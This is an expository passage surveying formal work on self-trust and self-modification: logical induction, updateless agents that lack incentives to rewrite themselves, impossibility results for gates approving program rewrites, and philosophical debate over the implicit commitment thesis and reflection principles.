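The margin of error avoids the liar paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would give "P(G) < 1" probability 1. Since G is equivalent to that statement, P(G) would also be 1, which is a contradiction. So P(G) is 1, and the assignment gives probability 1 to the false statement "P(G) < 1". The error is infinitely small, because the assignment also gives probability 1 to "P(G) > r" for every rational number r below 1.

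An agent with these probabilities can't be certain of the principle itself, because it is certain that P(G) < 1. If it were also certain of the principle and the laws of probability, it could repeat the argument just given and conclude with certainty that P(G) = 1. The existence proof also gives no algorithm, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible.

### Trust in later beliefs

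*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, constructs probabilities that a computer can produce. Each day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, while a separate program lists the theorems of a theory T. The probabilities act as prices in a market, and by definition no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

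As a consequence, for a computable sequence of sentences, the gap between the inductor's current probability and the probability it expects to assign on a given later day shrinks to zero in the limit. If the inductor correctly predicts its later probabilities, it comes to adopt them "in a timely manner" (*Logical Induction*), without waiting for that day.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this agreement falls short of trust. Suppose an inductor expects either to believe φ when φ is false or to reject φ when φ is true, and considers the two equally likely. Its present probability for φ and its expected future probability are both 1/2, yet it expects its future self to be wrong either way.

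The self-trust theorem rules this out in the limit. Let φₙ be the sentence considered on day n, let pₙ be a threshold, and let f(n) be a later day. Let Iₙ be 1 if the probability of φₙ on day f(n) exceeds pₙ by at least a small margin, 0 if it does not exceed pₙ, and in between otherwise. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

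Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ) − εₙ, where the error εₙ tends to 0.

Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give φₙ a probability above 90%, the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of at least about 90%. The margin is necessary because of sentences such as "on day f(n), this sentence will have a probability below 1/2". If the probability on that day is above 1/2, the sentence is false, so an inductor that knew the probability exactly would have a reason to disagree with it.

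The theorem sets no limit on the error on any particular day, so it gives no guarantee to an agent deciding on day 50 whether to hand over to its day-60 self. Demski and colleagues remark that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". Even late in the sequence, the theorem guarantees little about a supposition whose probability shrinks towards 0, because dividing by that probability can make a small error large.

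The guarantee also concerns later beliefs based on the same theory T, not a stronger theory. The inductor's probability that T has no contradiction with a proof below a given length does tend to 1, for any computable bound on that length, however fast it grows with n. But if T is consistent, the probability of Con(T) itself doesn't tend to 1, because T doesn't prove it. A logical inductor can therefore give a system that is considering adding Con(T) a degree of confidence in it, but never certainty.

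### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues use probabilities to answer the different question of when an agent would want to change its own later choices. In their model, a policy assigns an action to each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to take particular actions after particular other observations. Every policy with self-modifications has an "effective" version that has none but behaves the same from the outside.

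The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent judges an action by the probabilities it had before observing anything, so it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, while one using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. The theorems give conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

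| Theorem | Agent | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UDT 1.1 | Utility depends only on the effective policy |
| 2 | UDT 1.0 | The same, and a policy at least as good overall consists of actions at least as good individually |
| 3 | UDT 1.0 | A self-modification changes one choice and works like making that choice anyway; the agent knows its decision rule, coordinates its choices, and correctly values a best choice it has not yet identified |
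| 4 | UDT 1.0 | Like the third, with different assumptions about coordination and the value of a best choice |

Theorem 1 follows. A self-modifying policy has the same utility as its effective version, so it can't be strictly better than every policy without self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every choice, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

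UDT 1.0 needs stronger assumptions because an agent that makes its choices separately can coordinate them badly. Suppose an agent presses a button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects the other press to be red each time it chooses, it presses red twice. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself. Theorem 2 assumes that such cases don't occur.

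Theorem 3 comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. A self-modification forces the agent to take some action c in a later situation. By assumption, this modification is worth no more than behaving the same now and having c happen anyway. Having c happen is worth no more than having the best available action happen instead. The agent knows that its later self will choose the best available action, so it gains nothing by forcing the choice, even if it doesn't know which action that will be.

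The agent does need to estimate how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and they give no workable way to construct these. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

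None of the four theorems concerns a stronger logic. The modifications change the agent's actions but not its probabilities, so the agent never has to decide whether to accept a new axiom or rule. An agent with false beliefs may not want to change, because the theorems evaluate every option using those beliefs.

### Can a test accept exactly the improvements?

Several papers from 2026 set aside the agent's own reasoning and study whether any automatic test, or gate, could approve rewrites correctly. In Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate V receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always halt with "accept" or "reject". It is sound if every replacement it accepts scores higher than p, and complete if it accepts every replacement that scores higher than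 p.

No gate is both. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be the following program:

Run V on p and q. If V accepts, output 0. If V rejects, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

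Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit q that defeats a given gate. They also show that the problem remains if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list that contains at least one. The list can begin with a program that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if it doesn't, followed only by copies of p. Letting the gate toss coins and err with probability up to 1/3 doesn't help either, since a computer could try all the possible tosses and take the majority verdict.

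*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. No algorithm can decide, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified. This seems too strong, because Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm but still allows proofs about particular systems. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system can keep changing, provided that each update comes with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality.

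*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers gates that use a statistical classifier to decide which changes to accept. Scrivens shows that such a gate cannot keep accepting safe changes indefinitely while keeping the total risk of accepting an unsafe one finite, if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it measures and the permitted risk at step n falls like 1/nᵖ for some p > 1. The rate of accepting safe changes then falls so fast that its sum over all steps is finite too. Some slower schedules escape this result, but the classifier still accepts few changes over any realistic period. In one calculation, it accepts at most about 87 safe changes in a million steps, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that requires proofs. The proof-based gate escapes the limit because Scrivens defines it as sound, which leaves open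 how one would know that a gate is sound.

Moser and colleagues restore both guarantees by limiting the running time and the number of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The self-referential q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate within the time allowed for one candidate. But the guarantee now covers only the score under the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs for 2k tasks, where each update solves one more task within the limit and two fewer outside it. The measured score rises from 0 to k, while the number of tasks the program eventually solves falls from 2k to k.

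The general result is so broad because it requires completeness, which Gödel's theorem does not. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. An improvement that the gate misses may still be easy to recognize. Anyone who runs V on p and q and sees it reject q can conclude that q outputs 1. A second gate could therefore accept q, although it would fail on some other program.

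Gödel's limit remains even if we give up completeness. Suppose a gate accepts a replacement only with a proof in PA that it scores higher. If PA is sound, so is the gate, but PA doesn't prove its own soundness. Let p be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and outputs 1 if it finds one, and let q be a program that always outputs 1. Replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is, so the gate never accepts q.

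## Is it reasonable to trust a stronger system without a proof?

Most logicians who accept PA also believe that PA is consistent, and even that everything it proves is true. PA proves neither, but it would be odd to accept PA and doubt its consistency. According to what the philosopher Walter Dean named the "implicit commitment thesis", anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is also committed to certain sentences in T's language that T does not prove. The standard examples are Con(T) and T's reflection principles. If the thesis is right, a person with good reason to accept PA also has good reason to accept some stronger theories.

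Solomon Feferman held a strong version of this view. In 1962 he wrote that a reflection principle, unlike an arbitrary new axiom, expresses "a certain trust" in the axioms one already has. Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) quotes his later description of reflection as finding out what one ought to accept "on the same fundamental grounds" as the original theory. Gödel made a similar point in a 1951 lecture, that anyone who sees with certainty that some axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows something the axioms don't prove.

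The obvious argument for Feferman's view is that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so its theorems are true. But this argument requires a theory of truth such as CT₀, in which the soundness of PA is an ordinary theorem. Brauer (2022) points out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that the commitment is then no longer implicit, and the question becomes why we should accept the theory of truth.

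### Two principles that yield reflection

Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, derive uniform reflection without a truth predicate. They consider someone with a justified belief in a theory T, given by a definite list of axioms, and propose two principles about that person's commitments:

- **Invariance.** Suppose elementary arithmetic (EA) proves that some simple function turns every proof in T′ into a proof of the same sentence in T. Then accepting T brings all the commitments that accepting T′ does.
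- **Axiomatic reflection.** Suppose EA proves that, for every number x, the sentence φ(x) is an axiom of T. Then accepting T commits one to "for all x, φ(x)".

They also assume that people are committed to whatever follows logically from their commitments. Now let T contain EA, take any formula φ(x), and let θ(p, x) be the sentence

if p codes a proof of φ(x) in T, then φ(x).

1. T proves θ(p, x) for all particular numbers p and x, by checking p. This is the explicit reflection that Artemov uses. A simple function finds the right proof in each case, and EA can verify this.
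2. Let T′ be EA with all the sentences θ(p, x) as extra axioms. By step 1, we can turn every proof in T′ into a proof in T. By invariance, accepting T brings all the commitments of T′.
3. EA proves that every θ(p, x) is an axiom of T′, because we defined T′ that way. By axiomatic reflection, accepting T′ commits one to "for all p and x, θ(p, x)".
4. Accepting T therefore commits one to the same general statement, which is uniform reflection for φ.

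*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) shows that invariance is needed only for functions computable in polynomial time.

Step 1 by itself doesn't let T conclude that the sentences θ(p, x) are all true. That conclusion follows from the two principles together, but not from either one alone. Invariance still holds if people are committed only to T's theorems, and axiomatic reflection yields nothing new when applied to the usual list of PA's axioms.

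Łełyk and Nicolai argue that justified belief in T carries over to these commitments, partly because anyone can check whether a sentence is an axiom, whereas a search for a proof may never end. That is plausible for the usual axioms of PA. But the proof applies axiomatic reflection to T′, whose extra axioms we accept only because T proves them. Listing these theorems as axioms makes them easy to recognise but gives no new reason to think that all of them are true. Someone who doubts uniform reflection can therefore doubt that both principles hold of the same kind of commitment.

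Łełyk and Nicolai's axiomatic reflection requires one general proof in EA that φ(n) is an axiom for every number n. Suppose a separate proof for each n were enough. We could then add to PA's list of axioms every true sentence of the form "no number below n codes a contradiction in ZFC". PA proves all of these by calculation, so by invariance the longer list brings no new commitments. If ZFC is consistent, the list contains such a sentence for every n, so accepting PA would commit us to the consistency of ZFC.

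If a theory is flawed, the commitments that come with accepting it can be flawed too. PA⁻, which has the false axiom ¬Con(PA), refutes an instance of its own reflection principle, so anyone who accepts it is committed to a contradiction. Reflection thus exposes a mistake that a consistency test misses. FS, a theory of truth due to Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, is a harder case because all its arithmetical theorems are true, which might seem a good reason to accept it, yet adding uniform reflection for FS makes it inconsistent.

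### An argument from certainty

Brauer uses the notion of mathematical certainty to argue for local reflection, the principle "if T proves φ, then φ". A claim is mathematically certain when there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose T's axioms are certain but an instance of local reflection is not. Then there is a plausible situation in which T proves φ and φ is false. Since φ follows from the axioms, at least one axiom is also false in that situation, which contradicts the assumption that the axioms are certain.

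Brauer gives Q as an example of a theory that is certain. The argument doesn't extend easily to theories that we merely have good reason to believe. It would need the premise that if we are justified in believing T's axioms, and T proves φ, then we are in a position to be justified in believing φ. Nobody is ever justified in believing 0 = 1, so the premise would imply that nobody is ever justified in believing an inconsistent theory. Brauer accepts that this requires a very strong notion of justification. Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons for his axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

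### Positions that the thesis would rule out

Dean objects that the thesis would make some reasonable positions impossible to hold. One is finitism, which accepts only reasoning about finite objects such as strings of symbols. William Tait identified finitist mathematics with primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA. Another position is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers. Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason to accept it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept more than it proves. If the thesis is right, no theory like PRA or PA is stable.

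The additional commitment can be large. Georg Kreisel showed that EA plus uniform reflection for EA has the same theorems as PA. If someone accepts EA because they trust induction only for simple formulas, adding uniform reflection would commit them to induction for every formula of arithmetic.

Brauer replies that finitists never accept PRA as a whole. They can accept each of its axioms, but recognising the whole list requires a general concept of function, which they reject. They therefore have no description of PRA under which they accept it, and the thesis doesn't apply to them. On Isaacson's view, Brauer concedes that a creature might understand the natural numbers well enough to accept PA without having the concept of a proof, so the thesis should cover only those who have that concept. These replies keep finitism tenable, but they don't help anyone who wants to stay with PA and knows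 exactly what its axioms are. Anyone considering a formal upgrade of PA is in that position.

Nicolai and Piazza propose a compromise in which anyone who accepts T takes on a fixed "semantic core" of commitments, and any others depend on their reasons for accepting T. For PA, the core consists of the truth theory CT⁻ and the statement that PA's axioms are true. This core proves nothing new about numbers, but Łełyk and Nicolai observe that this depends on how we axiomatize PA. If we present PA as EA plus uniform reflection for EA, the core then proves that all of PA's theorems are true.

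### Permission instead of obligation

Horsten agrees with Dean that nobody has to accept reflection, but argues that people may come to believe, and even know, that PA is consistent without justifying it. His argument builds on Crispin Wright's answer to scepticism. Every inquiry has presuppositions, such as the existence of an external world. Wright holds that we are entitled to rely on a presupposition if we have no reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions no more secure.

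Horsten describes someone who is justified in believing PA's axioms and has never considered whether they are consistent. This person can reach Con(PA) in three stages:

1. The person notices a disposition to believe whatever PA proves.
2. The person realises that a contradiction in PA would undermine this whole practice, and then either accepts PA less firmly or comes to believe that it is consistent.
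3. The person works out that the arithmetical sentence Con(PA) expresses this belief.

The second stage provides no justification for the new belief, but Horsten considers the person entitled to it. It is also rational not to adopt the belief. Horsten knows mathematicians who continue to use ZFC without being confident that nobody will ever find a contradiction in it.

The entitlement depends on already having a justification for the original axioms. Someone who believes everything a guru teaches, and then notices this, doesn't become entitled to believe that the guru is reliable. Going through the three stages therefore doesn't separate good theories from bad ones. A person could go through them with PA + ¬Con(PA⁺), which has a false axiom but doesn't prove its own inconsistency, but they would have no justification for the false axiom.

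Cezary Cieśliński replaces belief with "believability". A sentence is believable when we have a reason to believe it that is normally good enough. Every theorem of T is believable, and so is whatever follows from believable sentences by modus ponens. If it is believable that every φ(n) is believable, then "for all x, φ(x)" is believable. Anything proved in the theory of believability is also believable. The resulting theory shows that ω rounds of uniform reflection over T are believable. We may actually believe a believable sentence only if there are no overriding reasons against doing so.

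Łełyk and Nicolai object to Cieśliński's last rule. A proof in T gives someone who accepts T a good reason to believe the theorem, but it is unclear why that person should trust proofs in the theory of believability. If we allow the rule only once, and only for theorems of T, then for any Σ1-sound T it makes nothing believable beyond what T proves. So the new strength comes from already trusting the theory of believability.

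Martin Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai argue that being entitled to both a truth predicate and uniform reflection can justify belief in new theorems. Fischer has also argued for uniform reflection from a conception of the natural numbers on which induction holds for any property we may later learn to express. On that account, reflection is a basic principle, like the axioms, rather than a presupposition.

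Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, connects the disagreement to two views of justification. On the liberal view, axioms can justify a belief as long as we have no reason to doubt their soundness, so an argument from the axioms to their soundness can give us a new reason to believe they are sound. On the conservative view, we must already have a justification for believing the axioms are sound before they can justify anything else, so the argument gives us no new reason.

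### Trust that lies outside the logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents could not approve their successors because no consistent theory proves its own soundness. In an online debate about this obstacle, one participant argued that an agent doesn't need to prove its logic sound. An agent that acts on proofs in a logic L already assumes, outside L, that L is true of its surroundings. It can apply the same assumption to proofs in L that come from someone else.

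Another participant replied that this only restates Löb's theorem. Let L′ be L plus the assumption that whatever L proves is true. An agent that makes this assumption is in effect reasoning in L′. It can rely on a successor that acts only on proofs in L, but not on one that also reasons in L′, such as an exact copy of itself. The first participant accepted the restatement but didn't think it was an obstacle, because both agents could agree to act only on proofs in L. But building the successor is also an action, so it would require a proof in L too, and the original problem returns.

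### Using a rule and accepting a statement of it

Relying on a logic is different from believing a sentence about it. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B, which imply Z, but doesn't infer Z. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise agrees and still doesn't infer Z. Achilles adds a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then so is Z, and the process never ends. To infer Z, the Tortoise has to use a rule, however many sentences it accepts. Hartry Field relies on the same distinction when he uses modus ponens without asserting that it always preserves truth.

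PA can use a new axiom with the rules it already has, but accepting a statement of a new rule may not be enough to start using that rule. In lectures in 1974, Saul Kripke asked whether people can adopt a basic rule this way, and Romina Padró later named this the adoption problem. Suppose someone who has never inferred an instance from a general statement accepts the principle that every general statement implies each of its instances. To apply the principle to "all ravens are black", they must first infer that it holds for this particular statement, which is itself an inference from a general statement to an instance. The principle is therefore useless to people who don't already follow the rule and unnecessary for those who do. The same is true of modus ponens.

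One answer is that the problem affects only a few very basic rules. Someone who already uses modus ponens and can apply general statements to instances can adopt the rule that infers p from ¬¬p by accepting a statement of it. Another answer is that people can learn a rule through training, and a computer program can acquire one through a change to its code, as when Milawa's "switch" command replaces the proof checker. These answers explain how a system can start using a new rule, but not why it should trust the rule.

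### Rules that justify themselves

A rule is easy to justify if the justification may use the rule itself. *The unrevisability of logic* (Hofweber, 2021) justifies the inference from ¬¬p to p this way. Suppose "¬¬p" is true. Then ¬¬p, so p by the rule, and therefore "p" is true. The rule thus preserves truth. Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular because it uses the rule it defends, though it doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise.

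Arthur Prior's connective "tonk", from 1960, shows how little such arguments establish. One of its rules lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and the other lets us infer B from "A tonk B", so together they lead from any sentence to any other. Yet the second rule has a justification just like Hofweber's. Suppose "A tonk B" is true. Then A tonk B, so B by the rule, and therefore "B" is true. The same kind of argument can be given for the first rule, and for any other rule that leads from a premise to a conclusion.

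Nuel Belnap proposed in 1962 that a new connective must be conservative. This requirement rules out tonk, but if it applied to all upgrades, it would also rule out CT₀.

Hofweber uses the rule-circular argument to set up a puzzle about revising one's own logic. Suppose a friend gives a classical reasoner a reason to stop inferring p from ¬¬p. The reasoner can prove, without any premises, that the rule preserves truth. That proof seems more certain than anything the friend can offer, so it would be irrational to give up the rule. But the reasoner also infers "p is true" from p and p from "p is true", for all sentences. Together with classical logic, these rules lead to the liar paradox and Curry's paradox, and hence to every conclusion, so it also seems irrational to revise nothing.

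Hofweber's solution is to keep all the rules but give up the idea that a valid rule has no exceptions. On this view, we are generally entitled to the conclusions of deductive reasoning, but not in the special circumstances that produce paradoxes. This fits how people react to the liar sentence, but a proof checker could apply it only if the exceptions were specified exactly.

Another objection is that the argument against revision is rule-circular. Hofweber answers that we have to evaluate every proposal with the rules we accept now. That is true, but someone who used tonk could give the same answer. Because this answer can defend any rule, it gives no reason to keep a particular one.

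### One upgrade or a series

The puzzle about revision is about giving up rules, so it isn't an objection to moving from PA to PA + Con(PA), which keeps all of PA's rules. The table shows how far each argument supports such moves.

| Argument | What it supports adding to T | How many upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Łełyk and Nicolai's two principles | Uniform reflection | One, or a series if commitments bring further commitments |
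| Brauer's argument from certainty | Local reflection | Any finite number, if T's axioms are certain |
| Horsten's entitlement | Con(T) | One |
| Cieśliński's believability | Uniform reflection, ω times | A whole series at once, unless there are reasons against it |
| Trust that lies outside the logic | Nothing | None |
| Rule-circular justification | Nothing, since tonk passes too | None |

Horsten's argument supports only one upgrade because it starts from a theory whose axioms are justified. After the first round, we are entitled to accept the newest axiom but have no justification for it, so a second round would need a further argument. By contrast, Łełyk and Nicolai study what happens when commitments generate new commitments. They prove that this yields at least α rounds of uniform reflection for every ordinal α below ω², and conjecture that it reaches at least ω^ω.

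The risk of unsoundness doesn't grow over the finite stages, because each of these theories is sound exactly when PA is. Anyone who is 99% confident that PA is sound should therefore be 99% confident that the thousandth theory is too. Beyond the finite stages there is a new risk, because we also have to trust that the ordering we use to continue the series is a well-ordering.

Even certainty about every step would not give us a final theory. Suppose we were certain that some computable list of axioms implied exactly the sentences that are mathematically certain. We could then be certain, by Brauer's argument, that the list is consistent, but its axioms would not prove this.
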